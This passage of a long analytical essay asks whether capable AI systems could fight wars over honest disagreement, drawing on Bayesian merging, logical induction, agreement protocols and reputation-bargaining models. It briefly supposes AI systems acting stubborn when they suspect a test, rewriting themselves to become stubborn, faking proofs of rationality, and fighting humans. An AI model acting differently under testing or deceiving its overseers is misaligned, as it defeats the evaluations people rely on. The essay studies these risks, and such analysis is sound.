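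With finitely many possibilities, an agent can satisfy absolute continuity simply by being open-minded and giving each one a positive probability. An endless series of observations has too many possible courses for that. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair gives probability zero to every particular endless sequence of heads and tails, although one of them will occur. Every agent has to give probability zero to a great many events, and the theorem requires two agents to agree on which ones.

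Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico pressed this objection in 1999. They called absolute continuity "difficult to interpret behaviorally" and thought economists found it plausible because of intuitions carried over from the finite case. Nielsen and Stewart add that rationality does not require it, since Bayesian theory has no rule about whose zeros an agent should share. The philosopher John Earman considered the idea that shared zeros help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart answer that this would settle by definition whether scientists share them.

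Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1994 that the condition cannot be weakened. If an agent's forecasts are sure to merge with another's in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, absolute continuity must hold. Nielsen and Stewart worked out what happens when it holds only in part. They split the first agent's beliefs into a portion that is absolutely continuous with the second agent's and a portion that the second agent rules out entirely. If the first portion has weight δ, the first agent must expect consensus with probability δ and polarization with probability 1 − δ. Polarization here means that the largest gap between their probabilities grows towards 1. The first agent must give probability 0 to the gap settling at 0.6, say, or swinging back and forth forever.

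Suppose Bob thinks every bias of a coin is equally likely, and Alice agrees except that she reserves a 20% chance for the coin being exactly fair. Alice must then expect consensus with probability 80% and polarization with probability 20%. If the coin is fair, she becomes surer of it as the flips accumulate, while Bob still gives exact fairness zero probability. They have polarized completely, but both forecast heads with a probability close to 50%. If they were rivals and the coin represented their wars, they would agree on the odds and could strike a deal. This kind of polarization therefore leads to war only if it also affects forecasts of who would win, as it does when B rules out the possibility that A is the favourite.

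Shared evidence can also drive such forecasts apart quickly, as in this example adapted from a coin-toss case by Nielsen and Stewart. A's vehicles work well on either snow or mud, but not both. A is 90% sure that they suit snow, and B is 90% sure that they suit mud. Both think snow and mud are equally likely on the day, so both put A's chance of winning at 50% and can easily reach a deal. Then both see snow fall. A now puts its chance at 90%, and B puts A's chance at 10%. No deal is possible unless war would cost the two sides at least 80% of the stakes, even though neither has made a mistake and both have seen the same evidence. More evidence about the vehicles could bring their forecasts back together, but they might fight before it arrives.

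Agents with limited powers of reasoning might meet an easier condition. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* considers Bayesian agents whose starting probabilities a computer program could calculate. A stream of data is algorithmically random for such an agent if it passes every test in a certain class of tests that a program could run for patterns the agent does not expect. For someone who thinks a coin is fair, a random stream of flips is half heads in the long run and contains no pattern that a program could use to win unlimited money by betting. Someone who expects heads a third of the time counts different streams as random.

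Zaffora Blando proves that two computable agents' beliefs will merge if the agents agree on which data streams are random, for several standard definitions of randomness. The proof shows that this agreement implies absolute continuity, so it is no weaker an assumption. The result gives absolute continuity a more intuitive meaning, since the agents must expect the same regularities in the long run. It does not explain why two AI systems with different designs would expect the same regularities.

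### When the meaning of the evidence is in doubt

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, ask whether agents will still agree in the end if they are slightly unsure what their evidence means. An inspector who finds nuclear residue at three sites in a country, for example, will suspect a secret weapons programme, but one who finds it everywhere will suspect the instruments. They use cases like this to show that agents learn how to interpret their evidence while they learn from it.

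Suppose the question is whether A's new weapon works, and both sides watch public tests that either succeed or fail. After enough tests, both know the long-run share of successes, ρ. A side that started with probability π that the weapon works then believes it with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × f₀(ρ)/f₁(ρ)).

Here f₁(ρ) is how strongly the side expected a share of ρ if the weapon works, and f₀(ρ) is how strongly it expected that share if the weapon does not. The number of tests does not appear in the formula. Further tests only make ρ more precise, and each side interprets ρ according to its own opinion of the tests.

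Suppose A is initially two-thirds sure that the weapon works and B is one-third sure. A expects 75% of tests to succeed if it works and 25% if it doesn't, while B expects 77% and 23%. Each thinks their own rates could be off by up to half a percentage point. Each also sees a 1% chance that the tests are uninformative, in which case any share of successes is equally likely whether or not the weapon works.

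If exactly 75% of the tests succeed, A becomes practically certain that the weapon works. B did not expect a share in that range, so it concludes that the tests are uninformative, and its probability that the weapon works returns to one third. If the weapon would decide the war, no deal exists unless fighting costs the two sides together at least about two thirds of the stakes. With any other share of successes, at least one side still fails to learn whether the weapon works, and the final gap between their probabilities is never much below one third. Before the tests begin, each side is 99% sure that it will learn whether the weapon works and that the other will not.

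The two sides agree for a long time before they part:

| Tests so far, 75% successful | A's belief that the weapon works | B's belief that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 97% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 61% |
| 20,000 | over 99% | 33% |

After 100 tests, B cannot tell 75% from 77%, so it takes the result as good news about the weapon. After 20,000 tests it can, and it takes the result as a sign that the tests are faulty. Acemoglu and colleagues prove in general that agents with small enough doubts go through a long middle period of near agreement. This effect would therefore be a small concern for armies that run a hundred tests, but a greater problem for agents that can collect and analyze enormous amounts of data.

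This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. Both sides end up expecting about 75% of future tests to succeed, so their forecasts of the evidence have merged. They disagree about the weapon, which they cannot observe directly.

How much the example proves depends on the kind of doubt. B changes its mind so completely because its expectations cut off sharply, with 76.5% inside the range and 76.4% outside. If each side's expectations instead fall away smoothly and very quickly, as in a bell curve, the lasting disagreement vanishes as the doubts shrink. If they fall more slowly, in proportion to a power of the distance from what the side expected, some disagreement remains even as the doubts shrink. Expectations naturally fall slowly when an agent is unsure of its own model.

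Even then the gap can be small. Suppose both sides start at 50%, one expects a working weapon to pass 70% of its tests, and the other expects 90%. Suppose also that the probability each side gives to other pass rates falls with the square of the distance from the rate it expects. Acemoglu and colleagues' formula gives a lasting gap of 10 percentage points as the doubts about these rates shrink. If the sides expect 75% and 77% instead, the gap is about a seventh of a point. So slight doubts produce a large and lasting disagreement only if the agents already differ a good deal about what the evidence should look like, or if the probabilities they give to other pass rates drop abruptly at some distance.

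### Learning by playing against each other

Rivals also learn from each other's moves. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer extended the idea of merging to players who repeat the same game endlessly. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, and always chooses a best reply to those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if neither player's beliefs rule out the play that actually occurs, each eventually predicts the other's moves almost correctly, and from then on their play is close to an equilibrium.

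This would not guarantee peace, because some equilibria include war, as in Fey and Ramsay's example of the two countries with hidden vulnerabilities. The players also learn only about moves that somebody makes. Two states that have never fought each other can predict each other's peacetime behaviour perfectly and still hold different beliefs about how a war would go. Acemoglu and colleagues cite earlier work in game theory that found such differences can last through any amount of interaction. The errors that last are probably those of sides that underrate themselves, because they settle and never learn that they were wrong, while sides that overrate themselves are more likely to fight and find out.

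John Nachbar objected in 1997 that players can rarely meet the requirement that their beliefs not exclude actual play. In matching pennies, for example, A and B each show heads or tails in every round, and A wins if the coins match while B wins if they differ. Suppose each follows a fixed rule without randomizing. If A learns to predict B, A wins nearly every round, and if B learns to predict A, B wins nearly every round. They can't both win nearly every round, so at least one player must have excluded the rule the other is following. The players could avoid this by randomizing in the equilibrium proportions, but a player choosing a best reply to uncertain beliefs has no particular reason to pick those proportions.

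Nachbar showed that the problem extends to many other games. If the players' beliefs cover a wide enough range of strategies, the best reply to those beliefs tends to fall outside that range. Players can avoid this by starting with beliefs that already fit each other's strategies, but then we have assumed much of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain.

In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a way around the objection. They constructed a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best replies to a wide range of beliefs about the class. The agents in it consult an idealized oracle that answers questions about what other agents with the same oracle would do. Real programs could only approximate such an oracle. The result shows that agents can each give some probability to the strategy the other is actually using, but not that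 ordinary AI systems would become such agents as they grew more capable.

### Which AI agents would converge

A language model gives some probability to every possible next word, so it never rules out any finite text. This is not enough to ensure that two models come to agree, because the agents who were certain of 30% and 75% did not rule out any finite run of flips either. Two models would need compatible expectations about the long run to reach lasting agreement, and developers do not check for that.

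Shared data helps because developers train many models on much the same public text, so two models from different companies may know the same history of wars and the same published facts about weapons. The evidence most relevant to a particular war, such as secret test results, is more likely to be private. Martin Cripps and colleagues found in 2008 that agents who start with a common prior and then learn from private signals come close to common knowledge of the truth if each can learn it and the signals can take only finitely many values. With infinitely many possible values, this can fail.

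Copies of a single model are the most favourable case because they start from the same beliefs and interpret the same evidence in the same way. They also share blind spots, so they may agree on the wrong odds, but that need not prevent a deal. The advantage fades as their training or experience diverges.

One-off encounters are the least favourable to agreement. In the example above, the sides needed hundreds of wars to agree closely enough when war did little damage, and a superintelligence that loses its first war may not get to fight another. It would have to rely on other evidence, such as other agents' wars, small clashes or simulations. Simulations can easily supply millions of results, and if both sides accept the simulator, their forecasts of its results should merge quickly. But each side must still judge how closely a simulated war resembles a real one, and running the simulator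 more often will not settle a disagreement about that.

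## Results on facts that are costly to compute

The theorems about shared evidence assume that agents know everything their evidence implies, an idealization philosophers call logical omniscience. Real machines need time and hardware to work out those implications, so two AI systems could have the same data about a possible war, interpret it in the same way, and still disagree about who would win because neither has finished the calculation.

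### Why probability theory assumes unlimited computation

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π to show where the assumption comes from. Suppose this digit is a 7. That is then a truth of arithmetic, which in standard logic follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires an agent to give a statement at least as high a probability as any statement that implies it. So an agent that obeys the rules must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has calculated only the first few places of π.

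Uncertainty about a fact that is hard to compute differs from ordinary uncertainty about the world because an agent can resolve it by thinking. An agent can work out what a known program will output, but not how a coin landed in another room. The statistician I. J. Good noticed in 1950 that probability theory did not account for this kind of uncertainty, and he later called a probability that changes through thought alone a "dynamic probability". For example, a chess player's opinion of a position changes as she analyses it, although no piece has moved.

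Leonard Savage, whose theory made these demands, remarked in 1967 that they could be wasteful. To comply with the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. That year the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a looser rule, under which an implication constrains an agent's probabilities only once the agent has worked it out. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this rule doesn't specify what probability the agent should use before then.

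The usual defence of probability theory is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks its rules a set of bets that is certain to lose. This doesn't help here because, as the philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990, a bookmaker can do the same to anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows. Only an agent that knows every logical fact would be safe, so the doctrine that rational agents with the same information hold the same beliefs applies only to such agents.

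### One simulator and two estimates

Suppose A and B have copies of the same simulator of a war between them, and both trust it completely. Each run starts from a seed, a number that determines all the chance events in the run, and ends in victory for A or B. A wins on exactly half of all possible seeds. That fraction follows from the program, so a logically omniscient agent would know it without running the simulator. A and B have to estimate it, and each can do at most 25 runs.

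Each side estimates A's chance of winning as the share of its own runs that A wins. These estimates scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If war costs each side 0.05 of the stakes, no deal is acceptable to both when A's estimate is more than 0.10 above B's. This happens in about 24% of cases, provided neither side learns anything from the other's stance. For example, suppose A wins 15 of the 25 runs on its own machine and 12 of the 25 on B's. A puts its chance at 60% and demands at least 0.55 of the stakes, while B puts its own chance at 52% and demands at least 0.47. The demands add up to 1.02, which is more than there is to divide.

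| Runs by each side | Typical gap between estimates | No deal if war costs each side 0.05 | No deal if war costs each side 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.14 | 24% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 7% | 36% |
| 400 | 0.035 | 0.2% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | practically never | 0.2% |

If each side does 10,000 runs, the problem disappears unless the losses from war are very small. If those losses halve, the two sides need four times as many runs to keep the risk the same.

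These agents are not biased, and they could also be calibrated. If each starts by treating all odds as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule, its estimates would be calibrated over many disputes in which all odds were in fact equally likely. Two such agents would still find no deal in 24% of the disputes in which the true odds were even.

The two sides can solve the problem without further computing by exchanging results. In the example, both would count 27 victories for A in 50 runs and put A's chance at 54%. Any share for A between 0.49 and 0.59 would be acceptable to both. A has no reason to trust its own 25 runs more than B's, so even without an exchange it should take B's refusal of a deal as a sign that B's runs went differently.

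A would gain if B overestimated A's strength, so A might run 100 simulations and report only the 25 most favorable to itself. If both sides have copies of the same simulator, they can easily prevent this, because the same seed gives the same result on both copies. They can agree on a list of seeds beforehand, divide it, and each rerun a sample of the other's work.

The result of a calculation is harder to share when it is a plan. Suppose A works out a way to attack that B has not thought of, although B had all the data it needed to find it. Showing B the plan would let B prepare for it. Agents can acquire secrets by thinking about different things, and they have the same reasons to hide these secrets as any others. Two agents with identical evidence could therefore fight because of private information, which counts against the strong claim.

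A simulator with fixed tactics also makes predicting a war look easier than it is, because the outcome depends on how each side would choose to fight. If both sides plan by computing, a full simulation has to include their planning. Faster hardware helps A predict a given opponent, but if B's hardware improves too, B's plans become harder to predict.

### What logical induction guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues asked how an agent should reason before it has finished calculating. They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the agent must buy and sell shares at its own prices, so if it gives a statement a 50% probability, it trades shares in that statement at 50 cents. A slow process proves theorems one after another. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while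 risking only a limited sum. A trader is efficient if a program can compute its strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

Suppose the agent kept the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day, and after the proof appeared, each new share would earn the trader 50 cents. To avoid such losses, the agent has to raise its price. For the same reason, it must learn every pattern that an efficient trader could detect.

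The algorithm combines efficient traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader, and adds more of them every day. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on. The large trader's total gains therefore never reach a dollar, so none of the traders in it can make unlimited profits.

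Many properties follow from this requirement. The agent's probability for each statement settles on a final value, and these final values are consistent with one another. If a program can quickly list a series of theorems, the agent learns to give them high probabilities early, even when their proofs take far longer to find. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, it learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7. Two logical inductors that start from the same axioms will end up agreeing on every statement those axioms can prove or refute, including the result of any simulation that is certain to stop.

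But they may take a very long time to agree. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm has "poor convergence bounds", and they prove that no program could calculate deadlines for logical inductors in general. Such a program would name, for every provable statement and every level of confidence short of certainty, a day after which the agent's probability would stay above that level. We could then find out whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the agent had missed a deadline. If the statement were provable, we would find the proof. If it weren't, the agent's probability would stay some distance below certainty, so it would eventually miss a deadline. Logicians have shown that no program can decide provability, so no program can calculate these deadlines.

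This theorem covers all statements together, so it does not rule out a deadline for some narrow class, such as the results of short simulations. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how an inductor's running time affects how fast it learns.

A logical inductor may also make any finite number of mistakes, since the requirement only rules out unlimited losses. An agent could therefore satisfy it and still misjudge the one war that mattered. The algorithm does not select which questions to work on, so it would not concentrate on who would win. Its inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

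### How much talking and computing agreement takes

Agents can avoid a war without finishing a calculation, because they only need estimates that are close enough for a deal, and they can reach those by talking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded in *The Complexity of Agreement* that agreement does not take too much communication. He had begun by conjecturing that it does, and that this might explain why even honest, rational people disagree.

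In Scott Aaronson's model, two honest agents with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates. He proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates will come within ε of each other after a number of messages proportional to 1/(δε²). This number doesn't depend on how much either agent knows.

To see why, imagine that Charlie hears every message between Alice and Bob but knows nothing else. If Alice and Bob are still likely to differ by more than ε, their messages will probably move Charlie's estimate by about ε. Each such move increases the average square of Charlie's estimate by about δε². Because the estimate lies between 0 and 1, its square can't exceed 1, so there can be only about 1/(δε²) such moves.

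In a version where the agents add a little random noise to their messages, they need at most 2/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ. If war costs each side 0.05, they can make a deal when their estimates are within 0.10 of each other, and they need at most 4,000 messages to get that close with 95% probability. If war costs each side only 0.01, they need at most 100,000, which is still few for machines.

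The agents must also work out what each message implies. Aaronson assumes that both can calculate the quantity they are discussing for any state of the world, and that both can draw random examples of what either of them might know. Alice draws many examples of what Bob might know. For each of these, she draws many examples of what Bob might think she knows, and so on, with one more level for every message. Using these examples, the two can imitate perfect reasoners so well that even a referee with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the difference.

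The imitation needs more than 2^36,864 calls to the basic routines to bring the two agents within 0.5 of each other with probability one half. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. For agreement within 0.10 with 95% probability, Aaronson's formula gives a number of calls with more than 200 billion digits. He expected better methods to reduce the number greatly, partly because he had not assumed that agents could draw examples that fit the conversation so far, which real agents probably can.

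*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes agreement methods whose running time grows only polynomially and which need no assumptions about how the data arise. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still lists two questions as open, namely when agents can reach agreement efficiently and when the estimate they agree on is roughly right. The first question matters more for avoiding war. In the simulator example, agreement is easy to reach because each side can summarise everything relevant in one number, its count of victories.

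Aaronson's theorem therefore weakens the argument that limited computation must lead to war, but only for agents that report their estimates honestly, and rivals who are bargaining have reasons not to. The theorem also assumes a common prior, which Aaronson himself does not consider a useful idealization. He thinks that five-year-olds at Sunday school are acquiring their priors about religion rather than updating a prior that all humans share. Since he had found that complexity was not a major barrier to agreement, he concluded that different priors are a more basic cause of disagreement.

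### Whether "bounded rationality" saves the claim

In 2000 the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner argued against Fearon that experts with the same public facts still disagree about what will happen. If so, two governments could share every secret and still expect different outcomes from a war. Limited computation need not be the cause, because experts may also have different priors, private impressions or reasons to make a bold forecast. But experts often keep their own forecasts even when they know each other's, which honest, ideally rational agents with a common prior would not do.

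Fearon had already set such cases aside as bounded rationality. That makes sense for listing the causes of war between perfectly rational states, but it is much less helpful for predicting what machines will do. Every physical agent has limited computing power, so no AI system, however capable, will ever be fully rational by Fearon's strict definition. Setting these cases aside keeps the theory intact, but it means accepting that any real agents could fight over a disagreement of this kind.

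The narrow claim can survive, depending on what it means to use evidence properly. If an agent must draw every conclusion that its evidence implies, then A misperceived its chances when it put them at 60% after 25 runs, and every physical agent will sometimes misperceive in this way. If an agent need only make the best use of the computing available to it, A did nothing wrong. The narrow claim then still holds, but it is compatible with wars in which both sides overestimated their chances after reasoning as well as they could.

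Whether more capable agents would fight fewer of these wars depends on why they disagree. In the simulator example, they disagree by chance, so more computing helps. Robin Hanson proved in 2003 that, under certain assumptions, if two agents with limited computing power knowingly disagree about the world, they must also disagree about something that doesn't depend on the state of the world, such as a mathematical fact. A and B disagree about the share of seeds on which A wins, and they can settle this by running the program on more seeds.

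More computing may not bring agents to agreement if they use different methods. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that if AI systems had roughly human levels of power, each side's chances in a war between them and humans would be unusually hard to estimate, because such a war would have no precedent and test scores don't translate into odds of victory. Even if the problem is equally hard for both sides, he adds, they may reach different conclusions from the same data because humans and AIs may use quite different tools to make predictions.

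Suppose A and B use different simulators, and A would win 58% of all possible runs on its own simulator and 46% on B's. Each side again loses 0.05 by going to war. With 25 runs each, no deal exists in about 56% of cases. With 10,000 runs each, no deal exists in more than 99%, because random error is then too small to hide the difference between the simulators. The two sides would have to compare their methods to find out which simulator was wrong, rather than add more runs.

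Goldstein recommends designing AI systems to analyse information in ways similar to humans, which would reduce such differences. He also expects many humans to be overconfident, because people who think of AI systems as docile tools may assume that humans would certainly win. A war that began this way would not refute the narrow claim, which concerns only sufficiently capable agents. But misperception would still have caused it, and the AI's own good judgment might not be enough to prevent it.

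## Game models of doubt about the other side's rationality

The AI in Goldstein's argument may reason well and still face humans who do not. Two agents that both reason well can have a milder version of this problem if either is unsure about the other. Most of the models so far assume that both sides are rational and that this is common knowledge, which is a much stronger assumption than rationality alone. Two agents can each know that the other is rational while neither is sure what the other believes, like the two generals who secretly intercepted the same telegram.

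### A doubt that helps

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other loses 1. When they play a fixed number of rounds, each does best by defecting in the last one. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two players with common knowledge of their rationality therefore get 0 from a 1,000-round game in which each could have got 1,000.

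People in experiments usually cooperate for a while and do better than if they had always defected. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explained this by supposing that B sees a small chance that A can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. This gives a rational A a reason to imitate such a player. If A defected first, B would know that A is rational, and both would then defect in every remaining round. While many rounds remain, A does better to give up the extra 0.5 from defecting and keep B uncertain. B cooperates because that works well against both a real tit-for-tat player and an imitator.

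If B thinks there is a 10% chance that the other player is playing tit-for-tat, the formula from Kreps and colleagues allows a defection in at most 236 rounds, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a million. They say their bounds are loose, so the true number is probably much smaller.

The same thing can happen even when B knows that A is rational. Suppose A realizes that B knows this, but B is not sure that A realizes it. A still cooperates until near the end, as if to deceive B, and B cooperates too, hoping A has not noticed that the deception failed. Cooperation remains rational as long as A's rationality is not common knowledge.

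But some doubts don't lead to cooperation. If only B's single-round payoffs are uncertain, and everyone knows that A prefers to defect, both defect throughout. If both sides' payoffs are uncertain, the players may either cooperate until near the end or defect from the start. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the tit-for-tat explanation in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well.

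### A standoff between two rational bargainers

Doubt does more harm when two sides have to divide something. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models bargainers who each have some chance of being stubborn, always demanding a fixed share and never accepting less. A rational bargainer can make the same demand, and the other side cannot tell whether it is facing a stubborn bargainer or a rational one.

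Suppose A and B both demand 0.6 of the stakes, a settlement loses value at a rate of 0.1 per period, and each side is stubborn with probability 0.01. The standoff then develops as follows:

1. The demands add up to 1.2, so somebody has to give in. Offering a compromise doesn't help, because it would show that the side offering it is rational while the other may still be stubborn. The other side would hold out, and the side that had revealed itself would do best to give in at once. Each rational side therefore only chooses when to accept 0.4.
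2. Waiting costs a side 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per period. If the other side gives in first, the side that waited gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.2. Waiting and giving in are equally good only if the other side gives in at a rate of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 per period.
3. A side that was certain to give in would be worth waiting for, and one that was certain not to would not be. So in equilibrium both sides give in at random, at exactly this rate.
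4. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. After ln(100)/0.2, or about 23 periods, every rational side has given in.

In general, if the sides demand αA and αB and discount the future at rates rA and rB, A gives in at the rate

rB(1 − αA) / (αA + αB − 1),

and B's rate is the same with the letters exchanged.

| Periods so far | Chance that the standoff has lasted this long | Each side's probability that the other is stubborn |
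|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 2% | 7% |
| 15 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 55% |
| 23 | 0.01% | 99% |

A rational side does equally well by giving in at the start or later, so it expects 0.4. Together the two sides expect 0.8, so waiting destroys a fifth of the value. This agrees with Abreu and Gul's calculation that two sides with the same demand α lose slightly more than 2α − 1. The average standoff lasts about two and a half periods. Two stubborn sides meet and never settle in only one of every 10,000 disputes.

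In 98% of the model's disputes, both sides are rational. They start with the right probability that the other is stubborn and revise it correctly, but they still lose a fifth of the stakes. If we treat the standoff as a siege or a blockade, this is another case against the strong claim but not against the narrow one. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer ran the model as a laboratory experiment in *Bargaining and reputation* (2015), and their subjects did imitate the stubborn types.

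### When the delay disappears

Making stubbornness rarer does not help in this example. If the chance that a side is stubborn is one in a million, rational sides still give in at a rate of 0.2 per period and still expect a payoff of 0.4 each. The longest possible standoff grows to 69 periods.

The loss persists because the two sides are exactly alike. If B demands 0.55 instead, the formula gives a rate of giving in of 0.30 for B and 0.27 for A, so B would convince A of its stubbornness sooner than A could convince B. A rational A makes up the difference by sometimes giving in at the start.

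| Chance that each side is stubborn | Chance that A gives in at once | Share of the value that two rational sides expect to lose |
|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred | 40% | 9% |
| One in a million | 78% | 3% |
| One in a trillion | 95% | 0.7% |

Abreu and Gul prove that the loss vanishes as both sides' chances of being stubborn shrink toward zero together, except when r/(1 − α) is the same for both sides, where r is a side's discount rate and α is the share it demands when stubborn. The loss also vanishes when each side could imitate stubborn types with many different demands. If both sides are equally patient, the one with the more modest demand tends to win, so each can secure nearly half by asking for about half. If one side discounts at 0.1 and the other at 0.2, the more patient side gets about two thirds.

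Exact symmetry is therefore a special case, but it might hold between two copies of one AI system if only one demand were plausible for them. The table also shows how slowly the loss can shrink. The results depend on stubborn types that never accept less than they demand. Abreu and Gul give an example in which a stubborn type would secretly accept slightly less, and their conclusions may then fail.

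### Seeming mad in a war

Acharya and Grillo apply this idea to war in *War with Crazy Types* (2015). They recall that Richard Nixon told his chief of staff he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 he sent 18 bombers with nuclear weapons towards the Soviet Union to give that impression.

In their simplest game, A can attack B or keep the peace. If A attacks, B can surrender or retaliate. If B retaliates, A can accept an armistice or start a total war. Suppose peace gives A 2 and B 3, surrender gives A 3 and B 1, an armistice gives A 1.9 and B 1.1, and total war gives both 0. If A's rationality is common knowledge, B would retaliate against an attack and A would accept an armistice, so A never attacks.

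Now suppose there is a 1% chance that A is crazy, in which case it always attacks and always chooses total war. In equilibrium, a rational A can no longer always keep the peace. If a rational A never attacked, B would take any attack as proof that A was crazy and surrender, so A would gain by attacking. But if a rational A always attacked, B would assume A was probably rational and retaliate. In equilibrium, a rational A therefore attacks about 10% of the time, and B retaliates against ten attacks in eleven. War breaks out in about 10% of disputes, and both sides are rational in ten of every eleven wars.

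| Chance that A is crazy | Chance of war | Rational A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| 1% | 10% | 2 | 2.78 |
| 5% | 50% | 2 | 1.90 |
| 20% | 0% | 3 | 1 |

When the chance that A is mad is below one in eleven, A gains nothing by seeming mad, because its losses when B retaliates cancel its gains when B surrenders. Above one in eleven, B always surrenders, so A gains and there is no war. B is worse off in every row with any doubt about A's rationality.

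Acharya and Grillo find a similar pattern in a fuller model where B can make offers and either side may be crazy. A rational side has a reason to pretend to be crazy, but if it does so too often, it stops being convincing. It also has a reason to resist, so that the other side won't pretend too often. If B is likely enough to be crazy, a rational A does not attack at all.

Seeming mad has another drawback. *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a study of international crises, finds that a reputation for madness makes a leader's threats more believable but promises of peace less so, especially if the reputation is very strong. An opponent who expects to be attacked anyway has little reason to give in.

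### Whether this is only private information

A defender of Fearon's list can reply that these models add nothing to it, because A knows whether it is stubborn and B doesn't, which is a case of private information. Kreps and colleagues note that we can redescribe their tit-for-tat player as someone whose payoffs make tit-for-tat the best strategy. We could likewise describe a stubborn bargainer as a rational one that would rather have nothing than accept less than 0.6. This reply seems right, and it protects the narrow claim, since B may be using its evidence properly when it doubts A.

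But the reply makes private information a much broader category than strength and willingness to fight. Acharya and Grillo point out that in the usual models even a tough side accepts any offer better than what it could get by refusing, whereas a crazy side may not. Abreu and Gul likewise distinguish doubt about an opponent's strategic posture from doubt about matters such as costs. Full disclosure of arsenals and finances would not end the standoff in their model, because neither side has secrets of that kind. In the example where B knows that A is rational, B is unsure only about what A knows.

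The defender has a better argument from calibration. If every superintelligence is in fact rational, one that gives each rival a 1% chance of being stubborn is miscalibrated and should learn from experience to drop the doubt. However, it would have to observe hundreds of rivals to tell a rate of 1% from zero, and there may never be that many superintelligences. With fewer observations, its evidence may support a small doubt, and a war that followed from that doubt would not be due to misperception.

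### Whether a superintelligence could prove its rationality

An agent that could prove its rationality might not want to. In the standoff above, if A proves that it is rational and B proves nothing, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6. If both prove it at the same moment, they can split the stakes evenly and get 0.5 each, more than the 0.4 each expects from the standoff. They therefore need an exchange in which neither goes first, such as the conditional disclosures that DiGiovanni and Clifton studied. In Acharya and Grillo's simple game, a rational A gains nothing from a proof when B's doubt is small and loses from it when the doubt is large.

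A stubborn agent has the opposite incentive. If it could prove that it would never take less than 0.6, a rational opponent would give in at once. Every stubborn agent would then offer the proof, and an agent that offered none would reveal that it was rational, so the standoff would end in this case too. But agents that can rewrite themselves would then have a reason to become stubborn.

Any proof also has to become common knowledge. Suppose A's message takes either one or two seconds to arrive, and B does not know when A sent it. A cannot be sure that B has the proof until two seconds after sending it, B cannot be sure that A is sure until later still, and so on without end. A time stamp from a clock they both trust solves this problem. Forgery is a harder problem, because an agent clever enough to prove its rationality may be clever enough to fake the proof.

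Two agents might be able to build a joint successor where both can watch, and transfer their resources to it in small steps so that neither could gain much by backing out. But they would still have to agree on what the successor should do, and a stubborn agent would be as stubborn about that as about the original stakes.

### Systems that their makers cannot fully inspect

Revealing a system's code proves little if nobody can work out what the code will do. Present AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training rather than on hand-written rules. Developers cannot fully predict from those numbers how a system will act in a new situation. Two such systems could exchange all their numbers without either knowing whether the other would back down in a crisis.

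Each superintelligence could run a copy of the other through simulated crises. If a system would refuse every compromise in one crisis out of a hundred, 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing a refusal. If it would do so in one out of a million, the same chance takes about 3 million runs. Even then, the simulations may differ from the real crisis in whatever would trigger the refusal. A rational system that suspects it is being tested also has a reason to act stubborn, since its opponent will give way more readily afterwards.

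Rivals will often have much less information. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that satellite images can show weapons and help to estimate the size of data centers, but not which algorithms run there or what those algorithms can do. The problem gets worse if developers keep their best systems to themselves for longer, though spies inside a project could reduce it.

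Training might also produce systems that really are stubborn. A developer who wants an AI negotiator that others cannot exploit might reward it for holding firm, and the system might then hold firm even when giving way would be better. A rival that knew of this incentive would have good reason to suspect the system it faced of being stubborn, even if that system was willing to compromise.

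## Game models of incompatible demands between informed agents

Two agents can fail to settle even if neither is stubborn, each knows the other's strength, costs and goals, and it is common knowledge that both are rational. This can happen because several settlements would suit both of them, and rationality does not determine which one they should choose.

### Two demands for one prize

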